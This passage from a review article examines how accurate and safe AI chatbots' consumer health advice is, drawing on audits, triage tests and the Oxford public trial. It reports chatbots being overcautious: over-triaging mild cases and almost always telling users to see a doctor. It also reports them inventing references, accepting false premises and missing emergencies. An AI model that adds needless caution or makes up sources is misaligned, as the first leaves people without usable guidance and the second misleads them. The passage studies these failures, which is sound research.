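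On the share of problematic answers, only the differences between Llama and the top two chatbots were statistically significant. Physicians judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, significantly fewer than the 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. Gemini's share was in between.

In one of the unsafe answers, Gemini responded to the question "Can you breastfeed with herpes?" by telling the mother that she could express milk from the affected breast and give it to the baby in a bottle. The advice was clear, practical and easy to follow, but the milk could infect the baby, and herpes is often fatal in infants. Several chatbots also recommended water for a child's constipation or mucus without mentioning the child's age. Water can kill a young infant by upsetting the balance of salts in the blood.

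The chatbots' most common fault was failing to ask the patient for necessary information. All four nearly always answered without asking anything first, so the physicians recorded this fault only when it made the answer problematic. When someone asked what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, none of the four gave an acceptable answer, because the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is. Each chatbot also left out an important fact in 18% to 22% of its answers. The rate of false or otherwise problematic content varied more, and was over three times as high for Llama as for Claude. A better model may therefore make fewer false statements but still leave out important facts nearly as often.

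The four chatbots often failed on different questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions, and all four failed on nine, including "How do you calm a racing heart?" The correlations between the ratings of their answers were only 0.26 to 0.38. A person who asked two chatbots would therefore sometimes get one good answer and one bad one, and would have to work out which one was good.

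### Invented references and reading level

People can ask a chatbot for sources to check its answer, but many of the references that chatbots give are wrong. Tiller and colleagues asked each chatbot for ten scientific references on each of several subjects. None of the 25 resulting lists was fully accurate. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 20% to 67%. Some references had the wrong authors or a broken link, and others were to papers that did not exist. References follow a regular format, so a language model can produce a convincing one from likely surnames, a likely title and a likely journal even when no such paper exists.

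Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, published in August 2026, found that the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves readers with less to check but avoids false reassurance.

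The answers in the Tiller audit were also hard to read. The team used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text, and plain English usually scores 60 or more. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43, while text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores about 76. Answers from all five chatbots scored between 30 and 50, a college reading level.

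Some later models write more simply. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 test using questions about a wrist injury, reports readability scores of 53 for ChatGPT 5.5, 47 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 38 for Copilot. All three chatbots' answers were still harder to read than the researchers' sixth-grade target.

The formula doesn't measure vagueness or poor organisation. The physicians in the Draelos audit checked for confusing writing directly, and it was the least common fault they found. They may not have noticed words that would confuse readers without medical training, so the two findings are compatible.

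### Accepting the premise of a question

Many of the bad answers arose because the chatbot accepted the question's assumptions. When someone asked GPT-4o how to treat "pregnancy sciatica", it gave advice on sciatica (pain along the nerve that runs from the lower back down the leg). The physician noted that the answer didn't mention that back pain in pregnancy can also be a sign of early labour. The Tiller audit included the question "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?", which assumes that there are benefits. Only two of the audit's 250 responses were refusals, both from Meta AI, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternatives to chemotherapy. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the chatbots very rarely challenged the question or admitted that they lacked the information to answer.

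The same thing could easily happen with an ergonomic question. Someone whose fingers go numb while typing might ask which wrist brace is best for carpal tunnel syndrome. A chatbot can compare braces accurately and in detail, but the numbness may come from a nerve in the neck, in which case a wrist brace won't help.

This behaviour has two likely causes. A language model produces a probable continuation of the text it receives, so a question that names a diagnosis makes text about that diagnosis more probable. Companies also train their models to be helpful, and Sambara and colleagues suggest that this training has equated helpfulness with answering the question asked, which a doctor sometimes has to refuse to do.

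The MedRedFlag dataset shows how often models fail to redirect patients' questions as doctors do. To find its questions, the team used GPT-5 to screen 33,090 Reddit posts with doctors' replies. For each pair, GPT-5 summarised the question the patient asked and the question the doctor in effect answered, then flagged the pair if the two differed. In one example, modelled on the real posts, someone finds a small bump under their arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. The doctor replies that lymphoma is rare and that the bump is probably a harmless skin irritation.

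The team then gave 100 of the patients' questions to five models and checked whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it still gave the information that the doctor had thought it unwise to give.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered as asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
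| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The two percentages for GPT-5 add up to 161%, so at least 61% of its answers must have done both. The correction was often easy to miss. Physicians looked at ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

MedGemma is a specialised version of Google's Gemma 3, with further training on medical material. It did no better here than the general-purpose models, and worse than Claude. The team did not test the ordinary Gemma 3, so the result doesn't show whether the medical training helped or hurt.

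Telling the models about the false assumptions helped only partly. When given a list of them with each question, GPT-5 corrected at least one every time but still answered as asked in 60% of cases. The list reduced the share of questions that Claude answered as asked from 60% to 33%. The models therefore had more difficulty holding back an answer than recognising the mistake. The test contains only questions that a doctor had chosen to redirect, so a model that also challenged reasonable questions in ordinary use could still get a perfect score.

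Retrieval, which added five passages from medical texts to each question, had mixed effects. All five models answered questions as asked less often, with MedGemma's rate falling from 74% to 43%. But they also corrected fewer false assumptions, and MedGemma's correction rate fell from 71% to 36%.

Mingole and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving their four models passages from a medical school's textbooks, guidelines and research articles. Seven reviewers, including only one fully qualified physician and four students, compared the new answers with the originals. They preferred Gemini's original answer in 136 of 140 cases and Llama's in all six, but had no clear preference between the original and new answers for either ChatGPT model. Gemini's lopsided result probably reflects a weakness in how the team built the system, but it does show that adding good medical sources can make a chatbot's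 answers worse.

The wording of a question can also change the answer even when the evidence stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked positive and negative questions about the treatment, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model classified each answer as reporting a higher, lower, unchanged or uncertain outcome. The answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question.

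The effect of framing is real but small, at about 4 percentage points, compared with the 24% disagreement between two answers to the identical question. Some of these disagreements are milder than contradictions, since one answer might report an improvement while the other calls the evidence uncertain. They are still a problem for any audit that collects only one answer to each question, as all three of these did, because a second answer might have changed whether the chatbot passed.

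Framing mattered more in longer conversations. In these, a simulated patient mentioned a friend's good or bad experience, then asked for reassurance, then announced a decision. Agreement was 78.4% with the same framing and 70.7% with opposite framings. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no difference, but every model had the same documents to work from, and in ordinary use a plainly worded question might lead a search to worse ones.

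Models also accept made-up claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in a study published by the Lancet group in January 2026, the most reliable model treated more than 10% of fabricated medical claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half. The newspaper also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by too much screen time, and put fake papers about it online. One of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to people who described sore, red eyes. The error came from the sources rather than from a false premise in the users' questions, so a chatbot that handles users' mistakes well could still make it.

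### Hard questions and ordinary questions

An error rate is an average over a particular mix of questions. If a share h of the questions is hard, the overall rate is:

overall rate = h × (rate on hard questions) + (1 − h) × (rate on other questions)

Half of the questions in the Tiller audit were open-ended. Of the answers to these, 32% were highly problematic, compared with 7% for the other questions, which averages out at 19.6%. If nine in ten questions had been open-ended, the same rates would have made about 30% of the answers highly problematic. Most real health questions are open-ended, as Eickhoff points out in ScienceAlert, and this would make the published figure too low. But the team also worded its questions to provoke problematic answers, which makes the figure too high. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*,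 the researchers acknowledge this, as well as the small number of chatbots tested and the speed at which companies replace them. Hedrih lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from 2022. The finding that half of the answers were problematic is good evidence that these chatbots could be led into giving bad answers, but it isn't an estimate of how often they mislead people.

In MedRedFlag, the 1,103 questions flagged as resting on a mistake were 3.3% of those the team searched. If GPT-5 answers 73% of such questions as asked, this failure affects roughly 2.4% of all questions of the kind people post on that forum. The true figure may be nearer 4%, because a physician who checked 60 of the unflagged questions found one that the search had missed. For people whose questions do rest on a mistake, however, the rate is 73%, and they are unlikely to know about the mistake.

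Tests with common questions about a single illness tend to give lower error rates, though not always reassuring ones. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions* (Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues, 2026), four surgeons rated answers to 40 frequent questions about breast cancer. The median accuracy score was 4.75 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 4.25 for Gemini. Reviewers in the mouth-ulcer test found 16 of 150 answers potentially unsafe. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, a 2026 test on hand, foot and mouth disease, found 10 of 100 answers unsafe. In the wrist-injury test, 8 of 44 answers were inaccurate or misleading, all from Copilot and Gemini, but reviewers considered none of the 44 potentially harmful.

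Small samples can easily miss rare dangers. If none of 44 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% (a standard rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of answers). Claude's 5.0% in the Draelos audit came from 11 unsafe answers out of 222, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%. Draelos and colleagues estimate that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions each month, and multiply that by 5% to get more than 2 million unsafe answers. A rate of 3% to 9% gives a range of about 1 million to 4 million, even assuming that each person asks only one question and that those questions resemble the search engine's suggestions. Newer models may have a different rate.

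None of these rates shows whether people would have been safer asking a doctor. Penn State puts the chatbots' error rate at roughly double that of physicians, but no physicians answered the competition's questions. Draelos and colleagues think doctors give unsafe advice far less than 5% of the time because doctors can see the patient and the medical record, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured this. A fair test would have doctors answer the same short questions under the same grading, though doctors would probably want to ask the patient questions first.

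## How urgently to seek care: the test of ChatGPT Health

Unlike the audits above, which graded whole answers, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, graded only the advice on how soon a person should seek care. The team, led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January 2026. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of cases that needed only care at home. The 52% figure comes from only two medical conditions, and in a later re-test of other models, such rates depended heavily on the form of the answer.

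### A general model in a health product

ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. OpenAI said physicians had helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, but also said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller member of the GPT-5 family.

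*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai's press release for the study, says ChatGPT Health has about 40 million daily users. That figure matches OpenAI's count for health questions across all of ChatGPT. In January, OpenAI was admitting only a small group to ChatGPT Health from a waiting list.

More than 70% of early users were still having health conversations in the main chat, outside the separate space, an OpenAI employee said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In July OpenAI relaunched the product for users in the United States as Health in ChatGPT. People who connect their data can now use it in any conversation, and the old space remains only as a project folder, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The page tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional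 help immediately.

The test made little use of the features ChatGPT Health adds. The patients were invented, so they had no records to connect, and the researchers typed any test results into the message. The findings therefore describe the model's judgement in January and don't show whether connected records make its advice safer.

### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They tested each of these 60 vignettes under all 16 combinations of four factors: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. They collected the resulting 960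 answers between 9 and 11 January.

Three physicians who co-wrote the study used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency for each vignette, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. They chose one correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

Each message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

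### Emergencies and mild cases

These are the results for the vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

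According to the abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, the most dangerous failures were in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". These percentages are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, though readers can easily take them for error rates.

All 64 emergency answers come from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in the other 27 answers, including all 16 in which the patient described only symptoms and history, so reports that it misses ketoacidosis are only partly right.

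The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was low and carbon dioxide slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a high level can mean they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately. ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

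After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers about these right. Across all six emergencies, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Both this figure and the 52% for the original two depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a general rate of missed emergencies.

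Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot struggled when there was an "element of time". The results fit this, although most of the evidence comes from one asthma patient. The same reviewer also pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so the 960 answers contain much less information than 960 independent answers would.

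The over-triage was mild. ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but told most of them to do things like book an appointment. The four scenarios were a sore throat, palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. The two with bleeding accounted for 50 of the 83 over-triaged answers. Many people would want a doctor to look at unexplained bleeding, even if the guidelines allow them to wait.

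One scenario described low back pain with general symptoms that can point to an infection or cancer in the spine. ChatGPT Health correctly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 31 of 32 answers. But the scenario included these warning signs, which a real user might leave out.

### Reassuring relatives and crisis messages

The study's abstract reports that recommendations shifted in borderline cases when friends or family played the symptoms down, with an odds ratio of 11.7. Answers differed from the baseline recommendation in 8 of 240 cases without such a remark and 32 of 240 with one. The odds of a different answer (the number that differed divided by the number that didn't) rose from 8/232 to 32/208, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same case. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence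 interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

The practical effect was small. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and very few borderline answers fell below the lowest acceptable level. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but this difference could be due to chance. The study gives little evidence that a dismissive relative makes the chatbot miss an emergency. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule out important differences.

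The results for messages about suicidal thoughts are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The team tested seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers (18%). In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained no measurements but never when the message included normal laboratory results, even though such results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

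The banner appeared in 17% of answers when the patient had a method in mind and in 20% when the patient did not. These figures don't clearly support Nadkarni's statement in Mount Sinai's press release that these alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner is also separate from the written advice. In the main test's psychiatric cases with one correct level of urgency, only one of 64 answers advised care that was not urgent enough.

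### The answer format and the missing questions

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for longer conversations, in which patients answer follow-up questions. A peer reviewer had already suggested letting the chatbot answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed options make scoring reproducible, and that real users would probably get worse advice because they give less complete information.

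Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how the wording of the message and the form of the answer affected the triage results of six frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They chose these models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They used the 60 original vignettes, without the remarks from relatives or the obstacles to care. Two models converted the free-text answers into letters.

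| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

These models missed more emergencies in free text than when they had to choose a letter, though part of the difference comes from the scoring. Every free-text miss was graded as advice to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. That is sensible advice, but the graders had to ignore the conditions and score only the main recommendation. A physician on the team reviewed 23 answers and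 judged 20 safe.

The answer format can still matter a great deal for a particular model and case. For an asthma case that the team wrote itself, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The researchers have since withdrawn the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that the format and not the models' ability causes the failures.

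Their results also differed between the two versions of the original asthma vignette. When the patient gave only symptoms and history, the six models together chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original format, and less often with the other formats. The physician on the team didn't agree that this patient clearly needed to go there, so some of the original 52% may reflect a disagreement between doctors. When the measurements were included, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original format, while ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16. The format can't explain that gap, and a more likely reason is that ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model.

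None of the four formats let the patient reply, so OpenAI's point about follow-up questions remains untested on these cases. In the free-text format, 60% of the answers gave advice that was conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies to be the most important missing experiment.

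Failure to ask for more information was the most common fault in the Draelos audit, and Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) have since measured it directly in *CARE-Bench*. They rewrote medical dialogues and consultations as 500 cases in which the patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right action is to ask for more information or to recommend care at home, an ordinary appointment or urgent care. When the right action was to ask, 11 models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. When the models failed to ask, they most often recommended an ordinary appointment.

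These figures may be somewhat too low. A grader model assigned each answer a single action, so it could have counted advice followed by a question as advice, and a length limit may have cut off 14% of the answers given without the instruction. But the order of advice and questions also matters to users, because someone who has to read three paragraphs on dizziness before reaching the questions may close the app without answering them.

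### Too much caution in the TU Berlin study

A study by the Division of Ergonomics at Technische Universität Berlin found that ChatGPT was too cautious. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Marvin Kopka and his colleagues entered 45 real medical cases ten times each into 22 versions of ChatGPT, producing 9,900 answers. The cases included a day-old tendon strain and a day of mild diarrhoea. ChatGPT had to classify each one as an emergency, a case for medical evaluation or a case for self-care.

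The best version was right 74% of the time, and accuracy had improved little since GPT-4. Cases suitable for self-care accounted for 70% of errors. Most versions never recommended self-care, although a few newer ones, including GPT-5, sometimes did.

In 42% of the cases, GPT-5 was also inconsistent, giving the right answer in some runs and the wrong one in others for identical text. Asking several times and taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy on self-care cases by up to 14 percentage points. The researchers warn users against doing this because it could hide an emergency.

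This is compatible with the Mount Sinai result. A chatbot that tends to recommend seeing a doctor gives advice that is too cautious for a strained tendon and not urgent enough for a severe asthma attack. The Berlin team chose cases to represent common complaints, so its set contained very few emergencies and could hardly reveal under-triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately tested the extremes and also found over-triage in mild cases. In their test, a program that always answered "within 24 to 48 hours" would have given acceptable advice 63% of the time, compared with about 81% for ChatGPT Health.

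Chatbots lean towards caution in psychiatry too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot 112 vignettes and made it choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 5.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, but 97.1% of all their errors overstated the urgency. Unlike most real questions, the messages contained every relevant fact, typically in more than 500 words.

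### The trade-off between under-triage and over-triage

Results for four general-purpose models in CARE-Bench show how large the trade-off can be. The table gives their results with the short instruction, along with those of two models with further medical training, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1. "Unneeded care" means recommending a professional when the right action was to advise care at home or ask a question.

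| Model | Urgent cases missed | Unneeded care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 14.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27.5% | 55.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 44.7% |

Among the first four models, those that miss fewer urgent cases also recommend more unneeded care. The two medical models do worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both measures, so a different level of caution doesn't fully explain their errors. As in the MedRedFlag test, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the medical training.

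The right level of caution depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that missing an emergency is k times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, and that the chance of an emergency is p. Sending the person to hospital is the better choice when:

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1)

If k is 50, the threshold is about 2%. A chatbot that follows this rule will rightly send many people to hospital who turn out to be fine.

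Emergencies are rare among ordinary questions, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of urgent warnings. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the cases that didn't need it. If 20 of 1,000 users needed urgent care, the model would recommend it to about 18 of them and to about 162 of the others, so nine in ten of its urgent warnings would be false alarms. Kopka similarly argues that ChatGPT's advice to see a doctor gives people no real guidance if it is almost always the same.

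To reduce both over-triage and under-triage, a chatbot has to distinguish the cases better, and more information about the patient helps with only some of them. In the Mount Sinai test, adding measurements cut over-triage of the mild cases from 95% to 34% but did not reduce under-triage of the emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56% of the emergencies with measurements and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

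## Members of the public using chatbots: the Oxford trial

Researchers wrote the messages in the triage tests above, but 1,298 members of the public wrote them in a trial led from the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026) that three chatbots working alone named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly searched the web.

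### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from the common cold and gallstones to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario gave the symptoms along with details of the person's life and medical history. Some details were irrelevant, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

The doctors agreed unanimously on which of five levels of care was right for each case: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms.

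The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website for research participants, between August and October 2024, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, each running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

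Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they thought relevant to that choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list, regardless of any wrong guesses.

### Results

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
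|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | About 43% |

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 47% for the control group. The control group was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions. The groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care, and 43.0% of all responses on that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

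Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for identifying an illness, but not for deciding where to seek care, because the chatbots made no measurable difference to that decision.

The gap between the models alone and people using them was also much smaller for the level of care, at about 13 percentage points, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models alone chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases, so people who followed their choices exactly would still often have been wrong. All four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, whereas most of ChatGPT's errors in the Berlin triage test were to choose care that was too urgent.

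Despite these results, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 91% to 99% when the chatbots received the whole scenario. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one, a drop at least as large as the one between the whole scenario and the conversations.

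The first loss arose partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those they added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article.

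The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, they wrote mainly about a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, they started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. One chatbot advised a participant in Britain to call a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

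Small changes in wording could also change the advice. Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one that they might have a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. It told the other to go to the emergency room.

The second participant had added that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever. Doctors treat a sudden, extremely severe headache as a possible haemorrhage, so GPT-4o was right to respond to those words. Its mistake was in the first conversation, where the symptoms already needed urgent attention. It could also have asked how the headache began.

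The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

Some participants made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot because it sounded human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". But participants could also correct a chatbot. When Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant guided it back to the right answer.

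### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict this

The team checked whether two cheaper tests would have revealed the same problem. One was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark on 236 questions about the ten illnesses. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on questions about an illness, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

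An exam question already contains the important findings, usually in medical language, and the model only has to choose from the options given. Nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention or work out what the answer means. The exam therefore tests the medical knowledge that the models showed when working alone, but not the two steps where people lost information.

In the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, better than real people on both measures. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

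Simulated patients' results didn't even reliably show which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients were 10 percentage points better at choosing the right level of care in one scenario than in another, real people were only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. This is probably because a model keeps its medical knowledge when it plays a patient, so it tends to mention the symptoms that matter and recognise a good suggestion. Real people also differ from one another much more than ten runs of one model do.

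### Objections to the trial

The participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford University, pointed out in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to keep asking than a participant paid £2.25, who may stop after one message. But the scenarios made the task easier in one respect, because doctors had already described the symptoms clearly. The invented illnesses make the absolute scores uncertain but affect the comparison with the control group less, because that group had the same scenarios and pay.

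The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a longer list was more likely to include a correct condition, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Some may have taken a chatbot's warning into account without writing down the illness. The control group also had easy access to the National Health Service's website, and people in countries without a similar public source might have done worse without a chatbot.

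Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) disclose in a press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, that Prolific helped to fund the research. Prolific earns money from studies with human participants, and the researchers recommend more such studies, so the funding could have biased their recommendation. It hardly affects the scores, which come from fixed lists of answers.

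The age of the models is a more serious objection. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the model used in the trial, and that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Better questions and clearer answers might have helped participants identify the illness, but better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the tested models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time.

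### Chatbots that ask questions first

Doctors rely heavily on asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) at Google tested whether a chatbot gains from the same approach. They offered an experimental chatbot to Fitbit app users between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 people with real symptoms completed a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information by asking either standard medical questions or questions that the model chose. The standard questions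 covered where the symptom was, when it began, how often it occurred and what made it better or worse. The Oxford participant with the gallstones scenario had left out two of these details.

The team counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's five suggested causes included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The four questioning versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. Versions that used standard medical questions were accurate 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot that keeps asking questions may therefore not need a carefully designed questionnaire.

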